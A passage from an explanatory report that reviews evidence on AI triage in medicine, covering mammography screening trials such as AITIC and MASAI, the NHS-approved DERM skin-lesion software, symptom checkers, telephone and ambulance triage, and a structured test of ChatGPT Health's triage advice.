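GEMINI, ScreenTrustCAD and the study by Lehnen and colleagues used paired designs, so follow-up cannot show whether the prompts reduced interval cancers. PRAIM has a control group, but any comparison will need the same adjustment for the radiologists' choices.

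A randomised trial of prompts alone would avoid this problem, but it would have to be very large. If prompts reduced interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.46 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 280,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than PRAIM had in either group.

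## Algorithms that reduce or remove human review of low-risk cases

In PRAIM and GEMINI, the alerts and extra reviews could only lead radiologists to look again. Software can also make a downward override, in which it reduces the default of full double reading to one radiologist or none if an examination looks low-risk.

Researchers first used stored mammograms to test whether software could replace some human review. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes a 2020 Swedish study in which software could have cleared many women without a radiologist and without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which software cleared normal examinations and recalled the most suspicious ones, leaving the rest to radiologists. This cut the workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%.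 PRAIM later simulated leaving normal examinations unread.

### AITIC: examinations that nobody reads

The AITIC trial tested the idea on women attending routine screening in Córdoba, Spain. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part, and each examination went through two strategies in parallel.

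In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, the Transpara software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal, and no human read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
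| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women, or about seven additional women for each extra cancer found.

AITIC was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method stays within a preset margin of the old one's performance or does better. The relative margin was 5% for both detection and recall. The AI strategy passed easily on detection but failed on recall, which rose by 14.8%. Allegretto incorrectly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall achieved noninferiority.

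The results depended heavily on whether women had an ordinary digital mammogram or tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices.

| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in readings | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers found | +1.6 per 1,000 | Little change |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Little change |

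Nearly all the extra cancers and extra recalls therefore came from digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy mainly saved work.

### Cancers in the unread examinations

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy alone found 54 of them, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in examinations that the AI strategy left unread, and 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with the software's help.

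ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the company's software to 54 missed without it. This omits another 13 cancers missed under the AI strategy, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

Eleven cancers among 19,917 unread examinations is a false omission rate of 0.06%, or about one in 1,800. A random selection of the same size would have included about 126 of the 198 cancers found by standard reading, so the software sorted the examinations very well. But 11 is a minimum, because some women probably had cancers that both strategies missed and that would be found only later.

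Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, a rate of about 1 per 1,000 unread examinations, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 for digital mammography. The software may be worse at reading tomosynthesis. Or radiologists may see more cancers with tomosynthesis, so that standard reading exposed more of the software's misses, while in digital mammography the radiologists and the software may have missed the same cancers. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations, and the numbers are small.

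### Would reading them be worth it?

The 30 extra cancers in AITIC must have come from the examinations that radiologists read, because leaving an examination unread can't find a cancer. In those examinations, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 13 that standard reading found, for a net gain of 41. Leaving the low-risk examinations unread lost 11 cancers, which reduced the gain to 30.

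This suggests a third strategy that the trial did not evaluate. Radiologists could use the software's help on high-scoring examinations and still read the low-scoring ones in the usual way. By the trial's counts, this would have found 239 cancers, compared with 228 for the AI strategy and 198 for standard reading. The estimate assumes that radiologists would have done as well on the high-scoring examinations while also reading all the others. They may have read more carefully because the software had removed most of the easy examinations.

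Finding the 11 additional cancers would have taken 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 each. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination that the software had tagged as normal. At that speed, finding each additional cancer would take about 16 hours, and probably longer with tomosynthesis, which produces many more images. In GEMINI, senior readers reviewed examinations that software had flagged and found an extra cancer for every one to five hours of staff time. A programme with a fixed number of radiologists might therefore find more cancers by moving their time from low-scoring examinations to suspicious ones.

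### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial reduced human review by less. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination that scored 10.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this pathway or to standard double reading, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. The table combines screening results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, final results from Gommers and colleagues, and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

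| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Total readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Unlike AITIC, MASAI found more cancers without a significant rise in recalls, and the two groups had almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765). The software group had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers, such as large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

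The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it overstates how much the software reduced missed cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that were found at screening. It was 338 out of 420 (80.5%) with the software and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) without it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the software group had 65 more. Some of these would probably have been found at a later screening round in the other group, and others may be overdiagnosed. If the 65 extra cancers are excluded, the software's sensitivity falls to 273 out of 355, or 76.9%. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from cancers that did not surface in the standard group during follow-up.

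### What a 20% margin allows

MASAI's main test was whether the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with the software than under standard reading. The rate under standard reading was 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed up to 2.11, or 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000. The trial met this margin because the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.18, just under the limit of 1.20.

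By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the software group (84 instead of 82) would have raised the upper end to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed.

The trial would also have failed if the two groups had done equally well, because with 93 interval cancers in each, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33. A trial with so few interval cancers can pass only if the new method does clearly better, so the result is more encouraging than "noninferior" suggests. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

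MASAI's 20% margin and AITIC's 5% margin allow similar numbers of additional missed cancers because the percentages apply to different rates. Five per cent of AITIC's detection rate is 0.32 cancers per 1,000 women, which is close to MASAI's 0.35. Either margin would allow roughly one more missed cancer for every 3,000 women screened, or 600 to 700 more a year in a country that screens two million women annually. Statistics can't determine whether the time saved is worth that risk, so a screening programme should set its own margin before relying on one chosen by others.

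MASAI also cannot isolate the effect of triage, because the software both marked suspicious areas on the images and determined how many radiologists would read them. The marks probably account for many of the 76 extra cancers, since removing a second reader does not directly help anyone find a cancer. They may also have helped single readers find cancers that they would otherwise have missed without a second reader. Separating the effects of the marks and the triage would require a third group in which two radiologists read every examination with the marks.

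Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says in Lund University's announcement that the trial demonstrated clinical safety and that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening. The evidence supports using the triage and the marks together, as MASAI did, so a region that adopted the triage without the marks would be relying on something the trial did not test.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

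The NHS already allows software to discharge some patients from an urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at their images. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, sets the conditions in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

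The software is called DERM, and a company called Skin Analytics makes it. It works as follows:

1. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens.
2. DERM labels it as one of several types, from melanoma to benign. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM chooses the most serious.
3. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on what to do if things change.
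4. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what happens next.

About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are not eligible, for example because hair covers them or because they are on the palms or soles.

Whether a dermatologist checks the lesions DERM labels benign depends on the hospital and the patient's skin colour. NICE allows hospitals to use DERM either autonomously or with a second read by a health professional for three years, while the company collects more evidence. It requires a second read only for people with black or brown skin, because there is little evidence on DERM's accuracy for them. One of the two main comparative studies included nobody with black skin, and only 1% of people in the other had black skin.

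NICE's committee did not initially recommend this. After stakeholders challenged the decision, a review panel concluded that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, and NICE changed the recommendation. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. In its updated *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE asks for separate data on autonomous use and on use with a second read, and no longer treats a comparison with remote dermatologists as essential for the final decision.

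### How many cancers DERM would discharge

The two comparative studies gave these results for detecting cancer:

| Study | DERM: sensitivity / specificity | Dermatologists: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, against remote review | 94.0% / 73.3% | 97.0% / 71.9% |
| DERM-003, against face-to-face review | 96.0% / 45.0% | 93.8% / 77.4% |

NICE's committee concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. This is much weaker than a finding of noninferiority, because a small study can easily fail to detect a real difference. Neither study tested for equivalence. In DERM-005, the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study would probably have failed an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points.

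The guidance reports sensitivity and specificity instead of a false omission rate, but we can estimate one. Suppose 1,000 patients are referred and 60 have cancer. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 73%, DERM discharges 689 people, 3 of whom have cancer, which is a false omission rate of 0.4%, or about one in 230.

NICE cites an estimate that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In the example, this would find about two more cancers among the 689 people, or one for every 380 second reads. At £17 per read, which is what the company charges for a read by one of its own dermatologists, the second reads would cost about £6,500 per extra cancer found. Follow-up would cost more, because second readers in data from two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges, which would keep roughly 150 to 190 people on the urgent pathway for each extra cancer found.

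*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate of missed cancers. The study covered the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England, where a dermatologist checked every discharge that DERM proposed. DERM had given a diagnosis for 311 of the lesions checked. The dermatologists discharged 231 of these and sent 80 for a face-to-face appointment. Four of the 80 turned out to be cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which NICE counts as high-risk, and three basal cell carcinomas.

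If DERM would have discharged all 311, its false omission rate was at least 1.3%. With only four cancers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 3%, so the result does not contradict the estimate above. The rate could also be higher because the 231 people whom the checkers discharged did not have biopsies, so the study could have missed cancers among them.

About 5% of the people the checkers kept on the pathway had cancer, close to the 6% for urgent referrals in general. The checkers were therefore not overcautious, at least by the standard the NHS already applies for urgent referrals.

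In the same study, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. DERM's figure comes almost entirely from lesions it had already sent to a dermatologist, so it provides little evidence about the patients DERM would send home. Earnshaw and colleagues make the same point and conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

### Staff time

The main argument for removing human review is the shortage of specialists. NICE cites a 2021 report that found 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England, 159 full-time vacancies, and at least ten trusts with no consultant dermatologist. In July 2024, 441,000 people were waiting for dermatology appointments. Some had painful conditions such as severe psoriasis, and urgent referrals can delay their care when they fill the clinics.

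An analysis for NICE suggested that autonomous use could halve the number of eligible lesions that go to a dermatologist on the urgent pathway. But whether this would free much time overall is less clear. A dermatologist who sees a patient with a non-cancerous rash can diagnose and treat it at the same appointment. If DERM discharges that patient from the urgent pathway, they may join the routine queue instead. Remote dermatologists can also discharge patients without a face-to-face appointment, and in DERM-005 their specificity was almost the same as DERM's.

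Patients who don't trust the result may go back to their GP, which would use up some of the time saved. The lay members of NICE's committee raised this concern and said they would prefer a face-to-face assessment. Earnshaw and colleagues cite a survey in which most patients supported AI that assists a clinician, but only a minority supported AI that works alone.

In breast screening the time saved is more certain, because a woman with a normal result needs no other appointment.

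### Losing the human check

In AITIC, radiologists working without AI missed more cancers than the AI strategy did. Supporters of autonomous reading cite this result, which is a good argument for using the software but not for leaving examinations unread, because most of the benefit came from helping radiologists with the examinations they did read. A programme can have that benefit and still have radiologists read the other examinations. The choice is between the extra cancers those readings would find and other uses of the radiologists' time.

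If radiologists stop reading low-risk examinations, the software's mistakes also become harder to discover, as with any downward override. We know about the 11 cancers only because radiologists in the standard strategy read the same examinations. If the software got worse after a clinic bought a new X-ray machine, staff in a programme that left those examinations unread might not notice for years.

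Mistakes by software can also be more alike than mistakes by people. A radiologist who tends to overlook one kind of tumour affects only the women whose mammograms they read, and a second reader may catch the mistake. Software with the same weakness affects every woman in the programme, and if nobody reads the low-scoring examinations, no second reader can catch the mistake.

Legal responsibility is less settled. When a radiologist misses a cancer, lawyers can argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, but when nobody has looked at the images, they would have to argue about whether the programme should have relied on the score. ScreenPoint Medical states that nobody should base decisions about patients solely on Transpara's analysis, and that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. A programme that copied AITIC's strategy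 today would therefore be going against the maker's instructions, and might find it hard to blame the maker for a missed cancer. DERM's intended use does include autonomous decisions. Allegretto reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues have called for more research on the legal and safety questions.

The current evidence fits poorly with what is permitted. In AITIC, about one unread examination in 1,800 contained a cancer that radiologists found, yet the software is not approved to work alone. In the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, human checkers found a cancer in about one of every 78 lesions, yet hospitals are allowed to stop checking most of these lesions. The comparison is rough, because most of the skin cancers were of a less dangerous type and a patient can watch a mole for changes but not the inside of a breast. Even so, a hospital that uses DERM has reason to keep the second read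 where national guidance does not require it.

For breast screening, MASAI's approach is better supported than AITIC's because MASAI measured interval cancers and AITIC's design could not compare them. MASAI's approach keeps one radiologist on every examination, so it reduced readings by 44%, compared with 64% in AITIC. A randomised trial could settle whether that radiologist is needed by assigning women with low-scoring examinations to one reading or none, but it would need to be even larger than MASAI because so few of these women have cancer.

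## Symptom checkers, telephone lines and the emergency desk

A symptom checker, a website or app that asks people about their symptoms and advises them where to seek care, has only the user's own account to work from, whereas software that sorts mammograms or moles has an image. A telephone helpline has little more than the caller's account. Designers have usually made the default advice cautious to compensate. Helpline clinicians then overrule that default for most of the callers they speak to, so telephone triage offers unusually large tests of downward overrides.

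### How rule-based triage builds in caution

A rule-based symptom checker follows a fixed tree of questions. A cautious one works roughly like this:

1. It asks about signs of immediate danger before anything else. A single "yes" ends the questions with advice to call an ambulance.
2. It then asks about less dangerous causes in turn, and stops at the first one it cannot rule out.
3. It recommends self-care only to people who have answered "no" all the way down.
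4. An answer of "not sure" rules nothing out, so the program treats it like a "yes" or passes the person to a clinician.

Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested NHS 111 online, the web version of the English helpline, with ten invented patients. Three of the five emergencies ended at the opening page, which tells people to call 999 for chest pain, signs of a stroke or sudden confusion. The other cases took between 8 and 22 questions. A mild stomach upset and a rash from a food allergy took the most, presumably because the system has to rule out many dangerous causes before treating a complaint as harmless.

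The checker recommended the right level of care in nine of the ten cases. In the other, acute angle-closure glaucoma (a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness), it offered a call with a nurse instead of sending the patient to hospital. Brown scored this as under-triage, but it was also a deferral, and its safety depends on how soon the nurse calls and what the nurse decides. Ten cases written and classified by one doctor can't establish an error rate, but they show how the checker's caution works.

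This design makes a false alarm more likely with each added question. It applies the earlier rule for two tests, acting if either is positive, to a long series of questions. If each of ten questions about danger signs raises a false alarm for 3% of people with a minor problem, and these errors are independent, 26% of those people will trigger at least one alarm. With twenty questions, 46% will.

### Four studies in primary care

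In a systematic review, Alamoudi and colleagues found four prospective studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care. All four tested rule-based tools, so the review provides no evidence about systems that use machine learning or language models.

| Tool | Compared with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaolo, Finland | Nurse's triage, 877 people | 17.2% | 29% |
| Prototype, Canada | Doctor's triage, 581 people | 2% | 27% (emergency department patients only) |
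| COVID-19 self-triage, United States | Emergency department visit within 48 hours | 12.5% (2 of 16) | Not reported |
| "Should I see a doctor?", Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice, 126 people | 11% | 8% |

Differences in definition could explain nearly all of the gap between the highest and lowest rates of under-triage. The Finnish study counted every rating below the nurse's, which gave 151 cases. The nurse considered the problem urgent while the tool advised non-urgent care or self-care in only 21 of the 877 assessments, or 2.4%. This is very close to the Canadian figure, which covered only missed urgent cases with a potential for harm. The Dutch comparison had just two categories, calling a doctor or not calling, so it could not detect an emergency that the app had treated as routine.

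Alamoudi and colleagues recalculated the results of three of the studies using a single dividing line between professional care and self-care. The under-triage rate was 5.9%, but its confidence interval, from 0.8% to 32.6%, is too wide to distinguish a safe tool from a dangerous one.

The review states that no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tools, but its table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four studies. The Finnish researchers did check their 21 most worrying cases and found no harm, and none of the Dutch app's misses involved life-threatening symptoms. No study followed patients over a longer period.

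There was little chance of finding harm, even with a careful search. The three studies that compared a tool with a clinician included 1,303 primary care patients in total, including 300 of the 581 people in the Canadian study. If none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 430. There were also very few emergencies. The Canadian tool recognised all ten in its primary care group, but its true sensitivity could still have been as low as 69%.

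Even a low rate of harm matters because so many people use these services. General practices in England received 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, though not all of the systems behind them use AI. At that scale, harm to one user in 10,000 would mean 830 people harmed a month, yet a study of 1,303 people would have an 88% chance of including no cases. According to Alamoudi and colleagues, the NHS announced a national rollout of AI triage through its app in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety.

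### Clinicians who overrule the helpline

At NHS 111, the software and the call handler make the first decision. A clinician usually makes the second, both there and in the other telephone services described below. Software may suggest questions, but the clinician decides the urgency. These studies therefore show what happens when a person relaxes a cautious default, but provide much less evidence about what would happen if a second algorithm did so.

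Anderson and Roland (2015), in *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients*, studied 1,474 calls in which the handler would have sent the caller to an emergency department. Experienced GPs reviewed each decision and kept the recommendation for 27% of callers, sent 45% to an out-of-hours or minor injuries centre, and advised the remaining 28% to look after themselves or do something else. The study measured the GPs' advice, so we can't tell from these percentages whether any of the 1,074 redirected callers needed the hospital.

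The news site Digital Health quotes the study's argument that, to operate safely, the helpline must recommend more care than may be necessary. An NHS England spokesperson replied that only about 8% of calls end in advice to go to an emergency department.

Much larger numbers come from callers whom a nurse at an urgent care provider rings back, a group that excludes those who go directly to an ambulance or an emergency department. As noted earlier, clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of these calls and raised it for 12%. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023) report in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery* that, of 36,424 callers whom handlers had rated as needing care within an hour, clinicians downgraded 92% and moved 17% all the way to self-care. They raised 9% of the calls rated "within 24 hours" to two hours or less. Chest pain and breathlessness were the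 symptoms most likely to lead to an upgrade.

The later study by Sexton and colleagues linked the same 98,946 calls to hospital records. About 3,000 of the callers went to an emergency department within a day and received one of its two most urgent ratings on arrival. The study's figures show how urgent the same patients had seemed on the telephone:

| Rating on the telephone | Call handler | Clinician |
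|---|---|---|
| Emergency or within 1 hour | 1,577 | 698 |
| Within 2 hours | 889 | 957 |
| Within 4–6 hours | 378 | 853 |
| Could wait longer | 159 | 493 |

Clinicians rated three times as many of these very urgent patients as able to wait more than six hours (16% compared with 5%). They also reduced the number of callers rated as needing care within two hours from 70,428 to 19,984, roughly 150 fewer such ratings for each additional very urgent patient they placed in the lowest-urgency group. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what would happen to 50,000 extra urgent cases in a service with limited staff, and on how much harm the delays do.

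The study can't measure that harm. Some of the 493 patients may have got worse after the call and gone to hospital because the clinician had told them when to go. About half of them were admitted. Anyone who died at home without reaching a hospital would not appear in the data.

Sexton and colleagues also report that 1.5% of all callers were admitted within a day despite being rated as needing same-day care or lower. For an auditor, the better denominator is the number of callers given such a rating. Clinicians gave it to about half of calls on average, so the admission rate among these callers was probably nearer 3%. Of those admitted, 63% left hospital within a day.

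The second opinion also depends on who gives it. In the 2023 study, clinicians at the 25th percentile rated 38% of their calls as urgent and those at the 75th percentile rated 70% as urgent, though all used the same software. In the linked data, the odds that a caller rated as non-urgent would end up in hospital differed about sixteenfold between clinicians near the two extremes, and more than fivefold between two providers. Calls shorter than five minutes and calls between midnight and 6 a.m. also carried a higher risk. Differences between callers may explain some of this variation, but an average error rate for "clinician review" clearly hides much of it.

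Callers overrule the advice too. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* covers 3.6 million calls about adults between 2013 and 2017. Of the callers whom the helpline directed to self-care, primary care or another service, 10.8% went to an emergency department anyway, and 39.2% of those were admitted to hospital. Among callers who attended after high-urgency advice, 38.2% were admitted. So people who went against the advice, or whose GP sent them on, were about as likely to be admitted as people the helpline had sent. Patients' ability to override the advice upward is an important safeguard, but it protects only those who are able and willing to ignore the advice.

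### Ambulance calls

The clearest evidence on downward overrides comes from a trial in Washington, DC. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the effects of nurse-led triage* (Wilson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,053 people who had called 911 with problems that the call-takers classed as minor. The trial randomly assigned half to the usual response, which was nearly always an ambulance, and half to a nurse, who could return them to the ambulance queue, arrange transport to a clinic or recommend self-care.

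| | Usual response | Nurse triage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 97% | 56% |
| Ambulance took the caller to hospital | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department visit for a minor problem within 24 hours* | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours* | 2.5% | 8.2% |

*Callers with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

The nurses' effect on ambulances was much larger than their effect on emergency department visits, perhaps because some callers found their own way to hospital. After six months, the trial found no difference in emergency visits, primary care visits or Medicaid spending. The city has kept the service, and The Lab @ DC's *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?* reports that nurses had triaged more than 52,000 calls by August 2022.

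Thirteen callers in the nurse group turned out to have a time-critical illness, and the nurses quickly sent all thirteen for an ambulance response. Wilson and colleagues conclude that nurse triage can be safe. The result is encouraging, but no misses in thirteen cases is also consistent with nurses missing up to a quarter of such patients. The callers had already passed one check for serious illness, so the result does not apply to callers whom that check rates as emergencies.

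Between December 2014 and February 2015, South East Coast Ambulance Service in England tried a second triage decision on more urgent calls, with much less preparation. It held back ambulances for some NHS 111 callers while paramedics rang them back. This allowed up to 10 extra minutes for calls in the second most urgent category, which includes strokes, and 20 for the category below. Carson (2016), in *Patient Impact Review*, found that crews were alerted after a median of 6 minutes 9 seconds for the more urgent group, compared with 55 seconds for callers with the same priority who had dialled 999 directly. For the less urgent group, the times were 13 minutes 31 seconds and 1 minute 10 seconds.

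Carson found no evidence that the project had harmed patients, but could not fully exclude harm in one of the cases examined in detail. The ring-backs also raised the priority of 89 calls, nine of them to the top category. These findings are weak evidence of safety because records of priority and timing were missing for many calls, the ambulance service did not hold data on most patients' deaths, and the review team decided against interviewing callers. Neither the service's board nor its funders had known the full details of the project, which stopped once they learned of it.

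A clinician can review a triage decision without delaying the ambulance. Under a later national scheme, clinicians check some calls in category 2, the second most urgent level. HSJ's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* describes three ambulance services that send an ambulance as soon as one is free, even if the check has not finished. A fourth, in the West Midlands, had begun delaying some ambulances by up to 23 minutes to allow time for the check. Sending the ambulance without waiting keeps the cautious default in place until someone has a reason to cancel it, but some journeys are wasted. NHS England told HSJ that the pilot had cut journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. NHS England was reporting on its own scheme, and how much the result means depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for incidents.

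### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers ran within four days of the launch. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They presented each of the 60 resulting vignettes, or short case descriptions, under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance.

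The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three doctors who co-wrote the study had set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. On the half of the vignettes that had a single right answer, the chatbot was right for 93% of the cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within 48 hours. It did much worse at the extremes, where it was right for 35% of the cases that needed no doctor and 48% of the emergencies.

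The study's headline result is that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 responses covered only two medical problems, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The study tested four textbook emergencies in a separate analysis.

| Emergency | Information given | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
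| Asthma attack | Symptoms and test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and test results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

If the main analysis had included the textbook emergencies, the rate would have been 17%. Both this figure and the 52% depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. The asthma result is still serious because the chatbot gave the wrong answer for the same patient 28 times out of 32. In its explanations, it mentioned a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning, then gave reasons to discount it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

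The format may have made the results look worse. The scale had nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and the emergency department, so the chatbot could not recommend seeing a doctor the same day. It also couldn't tell a patient to wait but go to hospital if the inhaler stopped helping, as a nurse on a helpline might.

The other half of the vignettes were borderline, with two neighbouring levels both acceptable. The chatbot almost never chose a level that was too low for these (3 of 480 responses), but it picked the less urgent of the two acceptable levels 61% of the time. It chose a doctor within 48 hours over the emergency department 73% of the time when those were the two options. NHS 111's question tree is designed to favour the more urgent option.

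In borderline cases, the advice also shifted more often when the patient's message included a comment from someone else, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. The share of responses in which it shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The comments included false alarms as well as reassurance, although the abstract describes the effect as that of relatives and friends playing symptoms down. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all of the shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable, and comments had no significant effect on the vignettes with one right answer. The test therefore gives little reason to think that a relative's reassurance could lead the chatbot to advise less urgent care in an obvious emergency.

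ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, but it did so unreliably. For one such patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood test results, which should have made no difference. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

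### From vignettes to real users

Vignettes are good for showing that a failure exists and what triggers it, because researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same. A study of real patients could not have shown as clearly that normal test results removed the crisis banner. Vignettes can also cover emergencies that would rarely appear in a study of 1,303 ordinary users.

They can't show how often real users would receive bad advice, which depends on who asks and what they type, or whether people follow the advice. In the Dutch study of the symptom checker, 60% of over-triaged users intended to do what the app said. In the American study, 53% of the people advised to seek emergency care did not visit an emergency department within two days.

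Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice. They support this with a randomised study of members of the public. Their argument is plausible, but their own results do not show that less information leads to more missed emergencies. The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 47% of responses when it had only symptoms and 56% when it also had test results, a difference that could be due to chance. In a real conversation, it could also ask questions, which might help.

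General-purpose chatbots did better in Brown's small test. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sent all five emergencies to hospital, including the glaucoma that NHS 111 online referred to a nurse, and both over-triaged a kidney infection. Those emergencies had the warning signs that guidelines list, like the textbook cases that ChatGPT Health also got right. The two studies are therefore compatible, and a supplier or a critic could get almost any result by choosing the vignettes.

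### Suggestions to the triage nurse

A patient who reaches the emergency department goes through triage again, usually with a nurse who can see them and measure their pulse and blood pressure. Software can use the same information to suggest an urgency level, which the nurse accepts or changes.

Most research on AI triage comes from this setting. In a viewpoint article, Alamoudi and colleagues describe a review of 22 studies, 19 of which used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. Controlled evaluations typically report that the software ranks a patient who needs urgent care above one who does not 82% to 94% of the time. Most of these evaluations use stored records or vignettes and measure agreement with clinicians, not delayed diagnoses or harm to patients.

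Accuracy on stored records does not determine what happens once a nurse sees the suggestion. Suppose that among 100 seriously ill patients, a nurse working alone would under-triage 10 and the software would under-triage 8, with 2 patients missed by both. The result depends on how the nurse settles disagreements:

| What the nurse does | Suggestions changed | Patients under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
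| Takes the more urgent rating | 6 | 2 |
| Always accepts the software's rating | 0 | 8 |
| Takes the less urgent rating | 8 | 16 |

A hospital that counted only how often nurses changed the suggestion would see 6% in the best case and 8% in the worst. It also needs to record the direction of each change and the nurse's own rating from before the suggestion appeared, much as radiologists in PRAIM committed to a reading before they saw an alert. Without that earlier rating, nobody can tell whether a nurse who accepted a suggestion agreed with it or deferred to it.

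Taking the more urgent rating looks best in the table because the table leaves out everyone who is not seriously ill. Brown cites a study of eTriage, a system in which patients arriving at two British emergency departments entered their own symptoms. Compared with the nurses' ratings, eTriage under-triaged 10.1% of patients and over-triaged 59.2%. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (weighted kappa 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If nurses had always taken the more urgent of the two ratings, well over half of the patients would have moved to a more urgent category, and the sickest might have waited longer.

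## Auditing a system in use

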